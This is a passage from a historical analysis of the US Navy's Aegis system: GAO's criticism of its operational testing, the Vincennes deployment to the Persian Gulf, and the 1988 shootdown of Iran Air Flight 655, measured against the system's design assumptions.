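Larger samples would have been expensive. The April 1984 trial reportedly cost $30 million for 11 targets. At that rate, using 29 targets to test one situation would have cost almost $80 million. Suitable targets were also scarce. DOT&E noted that the Navy had too few QF-4s, old Phantom fighters converted to fly without a pilot, and that no drone could imitate a bomber. A supersonic target that could fly close to the sea was still in development. The Navy also had no facility to test how a nuclear explosion would disrupt Ticonderoga's computers, although the designers had expected Soviet nuclear weapons.

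The test force gave the same shortage of targets as its reason for not setting a numerical threshold for success. The plan for the destroyer's air-defence tests called only for a "qualitative assessment". GAO accepted that too few targets could make the results statistically weak, but it rejected the claim that this prevented anyone from deciding beforehand what a good result would be. GAO's position seems right, because although a test of 11 drones can't measure a hit rate closely, setting a pass mark of, say, nine in advance would at least stop officials from calling six hits a success.

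Simulation was the obvious way to get more runs, since a computer at Moorestown could generate as many missiles as the testers wanted. But the simulated ship had to perform about as well as the real one for the results to be useful. In its fiscal year 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon's test office said Moorestown had shown an "excellent correlation" with the trials at sea. The auditors calculated the success rate at sea themselves, because the test force had never added up its results, and found that the claim did not hold for hitting targets. The figures are deleted from the public version of their report. The test office may have meant detection and tracking, for which the auditors did not report the same mismatch.

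Pentagon officials argued that Moorestown had correctly predicted how the cruisers' radar would perform at sea, and so would also predict how the new destroyer's would. But the destroyer's radar, the SPY-1D, had only detected and tracked targets there. The engagements at Moorestown were simulations with another radar, the SPY-1B. The test version of the SPY-1D had one antenna face instead of four, a commercial power supply and some substitute parts. In 1983 the Pentagon's previous head of testing, an admiral, had rejected a draft plan for the destroyer because Moorestown was not realistic enough. He wanted live missiles fired at realistic targets before a major production decision. GAO found no such test in any later plan.

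### Denny Smith and the Pentagon's replies

Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, had been questioning the trials for some time when he and three other members asked for the study. On 19 March 1986 the Pentagon's test director wrote to him that the cruiser tests had been as realistic as safety and equipment allowed. The director had not held the post during the trials of 1983 and 1984, but he judged them adequate. In September he reported to Congress that the trials also gave enough evidence to support buying the destroyer.

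Officers and the trade press were making the same case in public. *The New DDG-51 Class Guided Missile Destroyers*, a favourable MarineLink report from June 1985, quotes at length from "The Ticonderoga Story: Aegis Works", an article by a retired naval officer and his son, a serving commander. Aegis did work by the standard of 1974, when the question was whether one radar could find a drone and guide a missile to it. Smith and the Pentagon disagreed over what the trials had shown about how it would perform in a real attack.

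The auditors sided mostly with Smith. They found that the letter to him had omitted or failed to make clear some limitations of the trials, including the ducting in April 1984. The letter also compared the September 1984 trial with April's by how well the ship had tracked its targets. Tracking alone is a weak basis for judging the whole system, since a ship can track a drone perfectly and still miss it. The auditors' comment on the comparison is deleted.

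Chelimsky (1988) presented these conclusions for GAO in *Weapons Testing*, her testimony to a House panel on 14 September 1988. She named Aegis among the weapons for which the Pentagon had exaggerated the difficulty of tests, omitted unfavourable results and overstated performance. She added that the auditors had found no inaccurate statement that made a weapon look worse than it was. Mere carelessness should have produced some errors of that kind.

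The members' representatives had asked the auditors not to seek a formal reply from the Pentagon, though the auditors changed some of the draft after informal comments from the test office. Most of the testers' arguments are therefore known only from the auditors' summaries. A full reply might have made a stronger case, especially on what the Navy could afford. The Pentagon would have had more trouble explaining why the test office had not told Congress about limits that everyone agreed were unavoidable.

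After the shootdown, the press connected the study with the Gulf. Time reported that the six weapons in the study included the system on American ships there. But the auditors had mostly asked whether Aegis would perform as well against Soviet missiles as its supporters claimed. Vincennes hit the aircraft it fired at, and a lower hit rate would, if anything, have made it less likely to hit Flight 655.

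That July, Smith made a more relevant argument in the *Los Angeles Times* article "Beyond Visual Range", saying that the only certain way to identify an aircraft was to send a fighter pilot to look at it. An unnamed military expert told the paper that everything in Aegis was automatic "with one exception", the identification of incoming aircraft. Both saw identification as the weakness. Smith's remedy would have been hard to use against a raid of dozens of missiles, and in the time Vincennes had, it would have worked only if a friendly fighter was already close by.

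### Airliners and the test range

No public account of these trials describes a test in which a crew had to tell attackers from civilian airliners. Much of the 1988 study has been deleted, and the missing text could describe such a test, but the other evidence makes this unlikely.

Aegis was the only one of the six weapons for which GAO found no significant problem with the physical environment of the tests, and the checklist for that question included clutter and IFF. However, GAO compared the tests with the environments in the Pentagon's own requirements and did not assess whether the ship would end up in those environments. If the requirements assumed an ocean without airliners, an empty test range would have matched them well.

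The auditors set out only one requirement for the destroyer's air defence in detail, and it supports this reading. It called for simultaneous action against threats in the air, on the surface and under water, with and without help from friendly aircraft, but included nothing about neutral aircraft.

Planners almost had to keep airliners away from tests that fired real missiles, for safety. McCloskey, in *APL Sea Duty with the Surface Fleet*, describes the planning of a 1986 experiment in which other ships fired missiles using data from Yorktown. At one meeting a planner objected that the draft made no one responsible for making sure the range was clear, or, in his words, for having Yorktown "sanitize the range". A commander replied that this was another officer's job, and they wrote it in. The rule is sensible, but it means that the crew in such a test already knows that anything incoming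 is a target. In the earlier threshold formula, p is then close to 100 per cent before the radar has detected anything, so the crew gains little by waiting.

The same exercise did give crews some practice in telling aircraft apart. For five days before the firing, they ran simulated engagements against real aircraft, with one force flying from a naval base as the enemy and the other from a carrier as the defenders. McCloskey writes that Yorktown tracked dozens of these aircraft, and that Aegis could tell friends from enemies even when scores were in the air. This was good practice for a war at sea, but every aircraft belonged to one side or the other, as in the exercise that Vincennes held off the Philippines two years later.

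The Army tested Patriot on a similar problem in the summer of 1983. DOT&E reports that large numbers of aircraft flew against Patriot amid jamming, partly to find out whether it could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The same report lists no such aim for Aegis. The comparison is limited because the Patriot test does not seem to have included neutral aircraft either, and it did not prevent the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. The test does show that telling friend from enemy was a recognised subject for operational testing in 1983.

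A good test of whether crews could tell airliners from attackers would have needed many runs. To show, with the same confidence as before, that a crew mistakes fewer than one airliner in 100 for an attacker would take 299 correct identifications in a row. But the testers' reasons for firing at so few drones would not have applied, because the Navy would not have needed drones, live missiles or a cleared range. Moorestown is close to Philadelphia, so some of the live targets that Aegis tracked there from 1973 onwards were presumably airliners. A crew could have watched such traffic for days with its missiles disabled, while a few military aircraft flew among the airliners and gave misleading IFF replies.

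## Sending Aegis to the Persian Gulf

No public record shows that the Navy had run such a test by 20 April 1988. That day it ordered Vincennes to leave a fleet exercise early, return to San Diego and sail for the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and were both attacking merchant ships, and since July 1987 the Navy had been escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers that flew the American flag. On 14 April one of the escorts, the frigate Samuel B. Roberts, struck an Iranian mine. Four days later American forces retaliated in Operation Praying Mantis. According to the CIA's *Fighting Iran*, they destroyed two oil platforms and sank or disabled three Iranian warships and three small boats.

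Vincennes was the first Aegis cruiser to operate inside the Gulf. Another, Bunker Hill, had supported ten convoys in 1987 but stayed outside, in the Gulf of Oman and the North Arabian Sea, according to a Navy text reprinted by the military blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Vincennes went through the Strait of Hormuz at night in late May with 385 officers and crew. On the way it passed a tanker that was still burning 20 hours after Iranian speedboats attacked it, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

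Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, had opposed sending it. Cox does not give Trost's reasons, but writes that the Secretary of Defense approved the deployment anyway. The reference publisher EBSCO says the purpose was to cover the damaged Roberts on its way out of the Gulf. That may well have been one purpose, since the order came six days after the mine explosion, but the fullest official explanation concerns a missile.

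### Crowe's case for the cruiser

Fogarty's inquiry did not focus on the choice of ship, so Crowe defended it in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. He considered Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles the gravest threat to ships in the area. To attack, Iranian aircraft and gunboats had to enter international airspace or waters, where American forces could act against them. A Silkworm crew could fire from Iranian soil at a few minutes' notice, and the missile would arrive in "a matter of seconds". Crowe thought the Aegis cruiser was the most capable American weapon against the Silkworm, and that the most capable ship should be sent where the threat was greatest.

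The Silkworm was the Chinese version of the Soviet Styx, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tells Iran of Concern Over Hormuz Missiles*, so Aegis would at least face a relative of the weapons it was designed to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Detects Iran Work on Missiles* gives the Silkworm's range as about 60 miles and its warhead as 1,000 pounds. The CIA's *Iran's Silkworm Antiship Missile Capability* states that Iran did not need a prepared site and could even launch from a barge. Watching the known launch sites would therefore not have been enough. Iran had fired ten Silkworms at Kuwait, damaging the American-flagged tanker Sea Isle City and one other ship, and had built seven more sites around the strait.

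At 600 knots, an illustrative speed, a missile flies 60 miles in six minutes and ten miles in one. Crowe's reference to "seconds" therefore fits a launch at close range, where a fast reaction is also most useful. In the earlier example, an Aegis ship fired its first missile ten seconds after detection and an older ship after 50. If both ships detected a Silkworm as it left a launcher ten miles away, the older ship would first fire when the missile was less than two miles from it.

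This is a good reason to have an Aegis ship within reach of the launch sites, but it does not show that the convoys needed one. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Escorts 2 Tankers Into Persian Gulf* describes how the first convoy passed the sites in July 1987, with an older cruiser, Fox, in the lead and a destroyer and a frigate between the tankers and the Iranian shore. Iran did not fire that day, so nobody learned how well those ships would have handled an attack. The ten launches that the investigators counted were all aimed at Kuwait, at the other end of the Gulf.

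Crowe's argument also leaves out the problem that arose on 3 July, when a crew had to decide whether an aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas was military or civilian. A crew that detects a Silkworm missile does not face that question. Nothing in Crowe's argument suggests that an Aegis cruiser would identify such aircraft better than an older ship.

The argument also applies to a ship that stays on guard against missiles. Cox writes that Rogers repeatedly lobbied Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the Gulf, for a more active role than air defence. After the shootdown, Senator Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, complained that a billion-dollar Aegis cruiser had been chasing speedboats. Crowe did not explain how chasing speedboats helped defend against Silkworms.

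Crowe endorsed the deployment only as long as the missile remained a likely threat. In August 1988 the Navy postponed sending another Aegis cruiser, Mobile Bay, to take over from Vincennes. Spokesmen would not give the reason, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Won’t Replace Vincennes in Gulf With Another of Its Aegis Cruisers* cites military sources in Bahrain who linked the postponement to the expected ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. The postponement fits Crowe's condition and the critics' advice equally well, so it is not evidence for either.

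### The case against a blue-water ship

Crowe told reporters on the day of the shootdown that "we're fighting in a lake". Several former officials went further in the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, published a week later. James Woolsey, a former undersecretary of the Navy under President Carter, said that the Navy had designed ships like Vincennes for blue water, the open ocean, where few noncombatants would be nearby to confuse "men and computers". He called the Gulf mission the naval equivalent of a street fight and was surprised that nothing similar had happened sooner.

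Woolsey gives a good reason to expect mistakes in the Gulf, but he does not show that an Aegis ship was more likely to make them than another ship. An older cruiser would have had the same airliners overhead, the same ambiguous IFF replies and the same orders.

Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral who had commanded a carrier battle group, overstated the problem when he said that putting a ship designed for the open sea into a lake made "most of its special qualifications irrelevant". SPY-1 found the airliner over the runway and tracked it accurately until the missiles hit, and a quick reaction was, if anything, more useful against a Silkworm at ten miles than against a bomber at 200. Carroll's suggestion that such technology could lull commanders into thinking it foolproof is better supported. Fogarty found that Less agreed to the shot partly because of his confidence in Aegis, and Less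 had no usable data link with which to check what Vincennes reported.

James Winnefeld, a retired rear admiral who had led a task force in the Mediterranean, thought the small space and short decision time mattered less than the civilian traffic. The "real dilemma", in his view, was that commerce continued as usual during a small war. His explanation fits the design history best, because the designers had planned for short decision times but wrote almost nothing about neutral aircraft.

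Another objection is that, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out just after the shootdown, the Navy had meant Aegis to work within a large carrier group, not alone in a closed sea. In such a group, fighters flying ahead of the ships could look at an unidentified aircraft. Fogarty listed the lack of a fighter patrol among the reasons Rogers could not have the aircraft identified by sight. An older cruiser alone in the strait would also have lacked fighters, but the Navy had designed Aegis to work with them, and without them the cruiser lost one of the few reliable ways to tell an Airbus from an F-14.

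### Air traffic over the Gulf

Eighteen civil air routes covered half the Gulf, and 12 of them crossed the southern part and the strait. Oman's control centre handled 1,775 flights a week, or about one every six minutes, day and night.

Most of these flights gave the ships little trouble. An airliner that came from a neutral country and stayed high was relatively easy to identify, and Fogarty thought that crews would probably not see anything above 25,000 feet as a threat. Flight 655 was much harder to identify because its whole route was only 123 miles long, its assigned height was 14,000 feet, and it took off from an airfield that fighters also used.

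Flying on a civil route was also weak evidence that an aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used these routes, and Iraqi aircraft used them to fly to and from attacks on ships, so a captain who ignored every aircraft on them would eventually have ignored an attacker.

The obvious way to identify an aircraft was to ask its pilot, but each American ship had only one radio for the civil aviation band. Crews kept it on the international distress frequency, and changing to another preset frequency could take more than an hour, so they could call an airliner but not hear it talking to air traffic control. In September 1987 the United States had issued a notice asking all aircraft in the region to monitor the distress frequencies. Even a pilot who did so might not have known that a warning was for him, because the ships' standard wording did not clearly identify the aircraft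 they were calling.

On 8 June 1988 a Navy challenge nearly caused a collision. The frigate Halyburton was challenging a British Airways flight almost continuously as it approached Dubai to land. The crew acknowledged, made the turn the ship ordered and immediately came close to hitting another civil aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers lodged a formal protest, and the American embassy apologised. The crew had done what the Navy wanted, but the ship was directing their aircraft without controlling the other traffic around it. Better radio discipline by pilots would therefore not have been enough to make the system safe.

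The task force was slow to give its ships the information they needed about civil air traffic. It first sent them airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. They listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. Crews relied on notes from other ships for the IFF codes that airliners used. The briefing for newly arrived ships described civil traffic as "very complex but ordered" and told crews to be concerned about aircraft that departed from the normal pattern, but did not detail particular routes or schedules. Each crew had to learn the normal pattern mostly by watching, and Vincennes had been in the Gulf for about five weeks.

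### "Unknown assumed enemy"

From 14 May 1988, crews had orders to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy, with no exception for airliners. They could later relabel an aircraft as commercial if it met certain criteria, most of which the Pentagon deleted from the public version of the investigation.

The label did not authorize anyone to fire. Under the separate rules of engagement, a captain had to identify an aircraft positively before he could declare it hostile and engage it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. After the Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987, commanders had revised the rules to make clear that a captain did not have to wait to be fired on.

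For an airliner that the crew had failed to recognise, a great deal then depended on what counted as hostile intent. If an aircraft did not answer the radio, a standing order suggested other ways to get its attention:

- locking on with fire-control radar
- turning the ship to bring its weapons to bear
- firing flares or flashing searchlights
- training the guns on the aircraft
- firing warning shots

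If the aircraft was still closing and the captain judged an attack imminent, he had a right and a duty to defend the ship. The order also included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

Some of these steps would work on a fighter pilot but not on an airline crew. Airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects a fire-control radar, so the investigators expected no reaction to a lock-on. A pilot several miles away would probably not notice where a ship's guns were pointing. An airline crew that had missed the warnings and an attacker who was ignoring them would both keep flying towards the ship, so the failure to turn away was much weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed.

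A September 1986 supplement to the order called a suicide attack the most serious threat and warned that it would probably come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. The warning was reasonable, but it gave crews a reason to suspect even an airliner that was behaving normally.

In his endorsement, Crowe argued that even if nobody had reported an F-14, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. That is hard to reconcile with the rule on positive identification. The aircraft was closing and not answering, which might count as hostile intent, but then Rogers needed to judge its behaviour, and the label added only suspicion.

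General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and had ordered the inquiry, wrote on 5 August 1988 that he would have the task force correct its guidance that "all" tracks from Iran were assumed to be enemies. His quotation marks around "all" suggest that he objected to the breadth of the order. He also raised the criteria for labelling an aircraft as commercial, but the Pentagon deleted the details. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged, and Crist did not disagree.

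### How likely was an attack from Bandar Abbas?

The investigators' records allow a rough estimate of how suspicious a takeoff from Bandar Abbas was in itself. They list ten civil flights from the airfield on 3 July, under six flight numbers. Flight 236, for example, appears three times, to Bandar Lengeh, Shiraz and Tehran, and was probably one aircraft making several stops. So there were probably six civil departures that day, and only Flight 655 was due to cross the Gulf.

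| Departures from Bandar Abbas | Period | Number | Per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Civil flights, by flight number | 3 July | 6 | 6 |
| Civil flights across the Gulf | 3 July | 1 | 1 |
| F-14 patrols | 25 June to 2 July | 8 | 1 |
| Patrols by pairs of F-4s | 2 to 15 June | 25 | 1.8 |

The periods differ, and the F-4s may have been flying more or less often by July. The investigators also did not record where each patrol went, so the estimate assumes that every patrol flew over the water.

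Vincennes was tracking an aircraft that was heading out to sea. Among flights in that direction, military patrols outnumbered airliners by 2.8 to one, so the chance that the aircraft was military was about 74 per cent, though among all departures civil flights outnumbered patrols by about two to one. The time of day did not help much to identify the aircraft, because Flight 655 took off late, at 10:17 local time, and on three of the previous four days an F-14 patrol had been in the air from 10:30.

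It was therefore reasonable to suspect a military aircraft, but most military aircraft were not attacking anyone. The investigators mention no attack on an American ship by any of the 33 patrols in the table. Even with no attacks in 33 patrols, the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent, at the confidence level used earlier for the missile tests. Multiplying that by 74 per cent gives a chance of attack of less than 7 per cent. The Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on any ship was on 2 February, when two F-4s fired missiles at a Liberian tanker about 30 miles from where Vincennes later fired.

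But those 33 patrols flew on ordinary days, and on 3 July Vincennes was in a gun battle. During the fighting on 18 April, 11 F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas, and the cruiser Wainwright had damaged one that kept closing despite repeated warnings. One battle is not enough to estimate a rate, but the earlier rule for comparing expected losses can show how likely an attack had to be to justify firing.

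Suppose there is one chance in four that the aircraft is an airliner with 290 people on board, and that otherwise it is a military jet with a crew of two. Suppose also that a successful attack would kill all 385 people on Vincennes. If *a* is the chance that the aircraft is attacking, firing has the lower expected loss when:

290 × 0.25 + 2 × (0.75 − *a*) < 385 × *a*

This gives *a* > 0.19, so about one in four of the military flights would have to be attacks. If an attack would kill 100 people instead of the whole crew, the threshold rises to 0.73, and nearly every military flight would have to be an attack. In the open-ocean example, with a carrier at risk, the threshold was 0.10.

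Rogers was not supposed to weigh lives equally in this way, because the rules made defending his ship his primary responsibility. The estimate also applies only at the start, before anyone has checked the aircraft's height, speed or IFF replies. Even so, crews needed a good deal of evidence to conclude that a military aircraft was attacking, and the assumed-enemy label encouraged them to reach that conclusion without it.

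The task force's experience with radio challenges gave operators even more reason to expect that an aircraft worth challenging would be military. Between 2 June and 2 July, its ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

But the ships chose which aircraft to challenge, so the figures also reflect how well crews were already sorting the traffic. At the rate recorded by Oman's control centre, more than 7,500 airline flights passed through that month. Many flew high or far from any American ship, but two challenges is still very few, and one of the two was presumably Halyburton's. This is the best evidence against the idea that American warships could not cope with civil traffic in the Gulf.

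If Flight 655 kept to its timetable, it made the same crossing eight times during those weeks. Under the order, it was an assumed enemy each time, but the ships can have challenged it at most once or twice, so the label alone was not enough to get an airliner shot down.

The same record also suggests that Iranian military pilots rarely meant to attack. The CIA's chronology lists no clash between 18 April and 3 July, so the 125 challenges apparently all ended without a shot. At least seven were directed at F-14s, all in the second half of June or the first days of July. Several challenges may have gone to the same aircraft, so they can't be treated as 125 independent cases, but they show that an Iranian fighter near an American ship was fairly ordinary that summer.

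### What the crew had practised

The ships of Battle Group Foxtrot, which took part in Operation Praying Mantis, had spent ten months preparing for it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Operation Praying Mantis Surface View* (1989), their commander had them practise the rules of engagement and defence against fast boats and low, slow aircraft from their first time at sea together. They later also practised defending against Silkworm missiles and boarding ships. Vincennes left five days after receiving its orders and came under the Gulf task force's command 25 days after leaving.

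The crew was better prepared than those dates suggest. In February 1988 it had taken part in a four-day exercise that simulated escorting a convoy in the Gulf against Silkworm missiles, terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers. Before the Navy called the ship away from the April exercise, the crew had also trained against Silkworm attacks and fast patrol boats, and in the rules of engagement. Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness rating when the orders came.

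Because it left early, the crew missed the rest of the April exercise and two more exercises, one at Point Mugu in California and one in Hawaii, that ships normally completed before deploying to the Gulf. The crew made up some of this training on the way. During four days off Subic Bay in the Philippines, it fired two missiles successfully and practised against Silkworm-like targets and patrol boats. Instructors from the Navy's Aegis school also came aboard to teach what other crews had learned about using the radar near the strait. The crew held three exercises on the rules of engagement in May and then trained with the carrier group in the Gulf of Oman.

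The exercise most like the situation on 3 July took place on 9 May. Seventeen American military aircraft played the attackers, ten from the Air Force and seven from the Marines. The crew had to pick them out from many other contacts, including normal air traffic around Clark Air Base, so they had some practice with uninvolved aircraft nearby. But they relied mainly on Mode IV, which cannot tell an airliner from an attacker, and the investigators do not explain how the crew separated the two. If the crew mistook an airliner for an attacker during the exercise, nobody would have been hurt, and the mistake might not have been noticed.

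Rogers and his senior officers testified that they had been well prepared. Fogarty agreed that the ship was adequately trained for its missions, but wrote that if the Navy had to operate among airliners in a limited conflict, "we must train to that environment". He proposed flying some target drones like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated attackers, or having military aircraft imitate airliners. The February exercise had taught the crew of Vincennes to expect terrorists in aircraft. Fogarty listed no training exercise in which a harmless aircraft flew towards the ship during a fight and the right decision was to let it pass.

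## The seven minutes of Flight 655 measured against the design

On 3 July the crew faced that situation for real, and the ship's tapes recorded it in enough detail to compare with the Aegis designers' assumptions. The table follows the U.S. Department of Defense timeline. Times are in UTC, which was three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and ranges are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

| Time | Range | Height (ft) | Speed (kn) | Aboard Vincennes |
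|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | – | SPY-1 first reports the aircraft |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | Several operators are already watching the track |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | First warning on the civil frequency; an officer reports an F-14 to the task force |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | The same officer proposes to fire at 20 miles; Less agrees, but wants a warning first |
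| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Reports of a descent begin shortly afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | 380 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The first missile hits |

In the timeline, impact came seven minutes and eight seconds after detection, so SPY-1 must have first reported the airliner at about 06:47:35. General Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the recorded speeds. Rogers first heard of a possible threat about two minutes and 50 seconds after detection, when more than 40 per cent of the time between detection and decision had passed.

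### How much time the coast took away

At 383 knots an aircraft covers about 6.4 miles a minute, so it would fly the 37 miles from first detection to the ten-mile point in just under six minutes. If the ship had found the same aircraft 200 miles away, the distance at which Typhon's designers had hoped to hit bombers, the crew would have had about 30 minutes.

That comparison overstates the time available in the open ocean, because Soviet missiles would have arrived faster than a climbing airliner. The 36 in the earlier example cover their last 50 miles in two and a half minutes. The six-minute figure is also a little low, because an airliner that has just taken off is slow. Flight 655 took about six minutes and 47 seconds to reach the ten-mile point.

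No other ship's radar in that position could have detected the airliner much earlier. The plane was climbing at roughly 1,800 feet a minute, so it had been in the air for only about half a minute when it was first detected. By the horizon formula, an antenna would have to be about 1,100 feet above the sea to detect an object 25 feet high on the runway, unless ducting extended its range. Being closer did not help much either, since the frigate Sides, 32 miles from the airliner, first detected it at 1,500 feet.

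Keeping the cruiser farther from the airfield would have helped more, adding about a minute and a half for every ten miles. Judging by where the airliner fell, the chase after the gunboats had left Vincennes only about four miles north of its position at 06:10, which shortened the time by less than 40 seconds.

Aegis had enough time to shoot. A ship that met the ten-second requirement inherited from Typhon would have been ready to fire by about 06:47:45, when the airliner was still more than 46 miles away.

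The crew was much slower than the equipment. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced officer at the console that authorised missile firings. That officer repeatedly pressed "engage" or "assign" when the system required him to select a weapon, while another operator requested an illuminator more than 20 times without success. The fumbling, which Time reported that August, did not delay the shot, because the officer pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. But it had lasted more than a minute, and in the earlier example of a raid, a minute's delay would have cut the ship's engagements from 22 to 10.

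The crew lacked time to find out who was flying the aircraft. This could be quick if the pilot was listening, but if he did not answer, someone had to go and look. At 06:48, for example, the crew challenged an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft 64 miles to the west, and its pilot replied that he was on a search mission and would keep away.

The carrier Forrestal, in the Gulf of Oman, launched an F-14 and a radar aircraft at 06:47, the same minute the airliner took off. A fighter flying at 600 knots takes ten minutes to cover 100 miles, so from that distance it could have arrived in time with 30 minutes' warning, but not with seven. The radar aircraft joined the data link about two minutes after launch and received the track from Vincennes, but never detected the airliner with its own sensors. The designers had assumed that such aircraft would already be working ahead of the ships when a threat appeared.

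Some of the checks the crew did not make would have taken only seconds. Crist wrote that a quick look at the console in front of him would have shown the air-warfare officer that the airliner was climbing. The officer had about a minute and 40 seconds to look, but instead he passed on what others were telling him.

### Crowe's argument from geography

Crowe blamed geography rather than Aegis, mainly because of the short warning time. He argued that the radar's long range normally gives operators more time "to gather data, and to make considered judgments", but that a nearby airfield takes that time away.

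He was right about range. The last 150 miles of a radar's 200-mile range are no help if the aircraft starts 47 miles away. But the advantages Crowe had listed also included fast reaction, the capacity to track many targets, automatic sharing of data with other units, and displays that combine information from several sources. The coast did not slow the system's reaction or overload its tracking. Data sharing also worked between ships, although Less's headquarters had no usable link.

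Crowe's own recommendations on the displays weaken the argument. In the U.S. Department of Defense endorsement, he described visiting an Aegis mock-up with Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense. Both thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the large screens to show vital data, and suggested a label showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

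Such a label would have shown Rogers the correct measurement during the half-minute when his crew was reporting the opposite. It would have made the seven minutes easier to use, though no longer. The crew had so little time because Bandar Abbas was close, and the design of the screens helps explain why a correct measurement did not reach the captain in that time.

Time reported that some people in Washington suspected officials of leaking the finding of human error to protect Aegis from criticism. Crowe defended the system, but he also expressed doubts about its displays, which he probably would have left out if he had cared only about its reputation.

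### Rules written for a faster enemy

The one identification rule in the declassified findings was meant for an attacker quite unlike anything flying from Bandar Abbas. The rule, named HIFASTTHR (presumably for "high, fast threat"), covered tracks above 55,000 feet with speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots, about two to four times the speed of sound at that height.

Even a real Iranian F-14 would probably not have met the conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense findings list observed speeds for Iranian F-14s of 250 knots while climbing to a patrol station, 350 to 400 on patrol and 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft. The rule fits a high-flying Soviet missile much better, though the investigators do not record who wrote it or why it was active in the Gulf.

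The narrow automatic rule did no harm on 3 July because it never applied. The airliner got its assumed-enemy label under the much broader standing order about tracks from Iran.

Two other statements were supposed to alert operators to incoming aircraft:

- an inbound track 45 to 55 miles away, at any height up to 90,000 feet
- an inbound track 15 to 30 miles away

Flight 655 seems to have met both sets of conditions. It first appeared at 47 miles, so it spent perhaps half a minute in the outer band. It took about two and a half minutes to cross the inner one. Yet the investigators wrote that "no target tripped the Alert Doctrine during the engagement period", and did not explain why.

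The crew may have entered the alerts without switching them on. The findings describe the IFF rule, but not the alerts, as "activated". "Engagement period" may also have meant only the final seconds, when the airliner was already inside 15 miles. A very short stay in the outer band might explain one missed alert but not the other.

Outsiders could not raise the question at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon had deleted the doctrine statements from the 53-page public version that Carlucci and Crowe released in August 1988.

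The missing alerts probably made little difference, because at least six operators had called up the track's details within the first minute and already knew an aircraft was coming. A more useful rule would have marked tracks that were inside an airway, flying at an airliner's speed and giving a civil IFF reply. The conditions Montgomery lists for doctrine statements seem to allow such a rule. The mark could not have proved the aircraft harmless, since a fighter could imitate an airliner, but it would have given the crew some evidence that it was.

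### Ordinary flying read as an attack

When the track appeared, an operator checked the airline timetable at his console, but Flight 655 was running 27 minutes late. Crowe later listed the delay among the circumstances that made the aircraft suspicious. A punctual departure would have been good evidence that the track was an airliner. The delay removed that evidence, but airliners are often late, and a delay does not make an attack more likely.

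The aircraft's position in the airway misled the crew in a similar way. It was 3.35 miles from the centreline of a corridor that extended ten miles to either side. But Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre, and his air-warfare officer's screen showed the airway as a single line, so an aircraft well inside the corridor would appear to have left its route. Crowe judged the point peripheral, since an attacker might fly in an airway as a disguise.

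By 06:54 the gun battle had also brought Vincennes to within a mile of the air route's centreline. An airliner that kept exactly to the route would have flown almost over the ship, so an approach from the north-east was very weak evidence of the pilot's intentions.

Crowe also wrote that the aircraft was heading directly at Vincennes. That was nearly true at first but not later. In a warning at 06:52, the crew gave the aircraft's course as 210 degrees and the bearing from the aircraft to the ship as 201 degrees, at a range of 20 miles. An aircraft on a course nine degrees to one side of a ship 20 miles away will miss it by:

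20 × sin 9° ≈ 3.1 miles

The same calculation for the moment the missiles hit gives a miss of 3.8 miles. The crew was broadcasting the numbers needed to work this out, but probably nobody had time to do the trigonometry. A miss of three or four miles would not have ruled out an attack, because a fighter can release a missile from a distance. Elmer Montgomery was also only a few miles away, and the air-warfare officer thought the aircraft had turned towards that ship.

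The officer remembered the turn as coming after Rogers ordered the crew to light up the aircraft with a fire-control radar, which would make the turn look like a fighter pilot's reaction. But the recorded button presses suggest that the crew did not assign a radar to do this until after Rogers had turned the key. If so, the officer linked the turn to something that had not yet happened.

The lack of a radio reply also meant less than it seemed. More than half of the warnings went out on the military distress frequency, where, according to the task force's briefing for arriving ships, "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an online record of air accidents, notes that the ship's crew addressed the warnings to an "Iranian aircraft", "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who did hear a warning addressed in either of the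 last two ways would have had good reason to think it was meant for another aircraft.

The Vincennes crew addressed their warnings on the civil frequency to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Only the final warning, which the Sides sent about half a minute before Rogers turned the firing key, included a transponder code.

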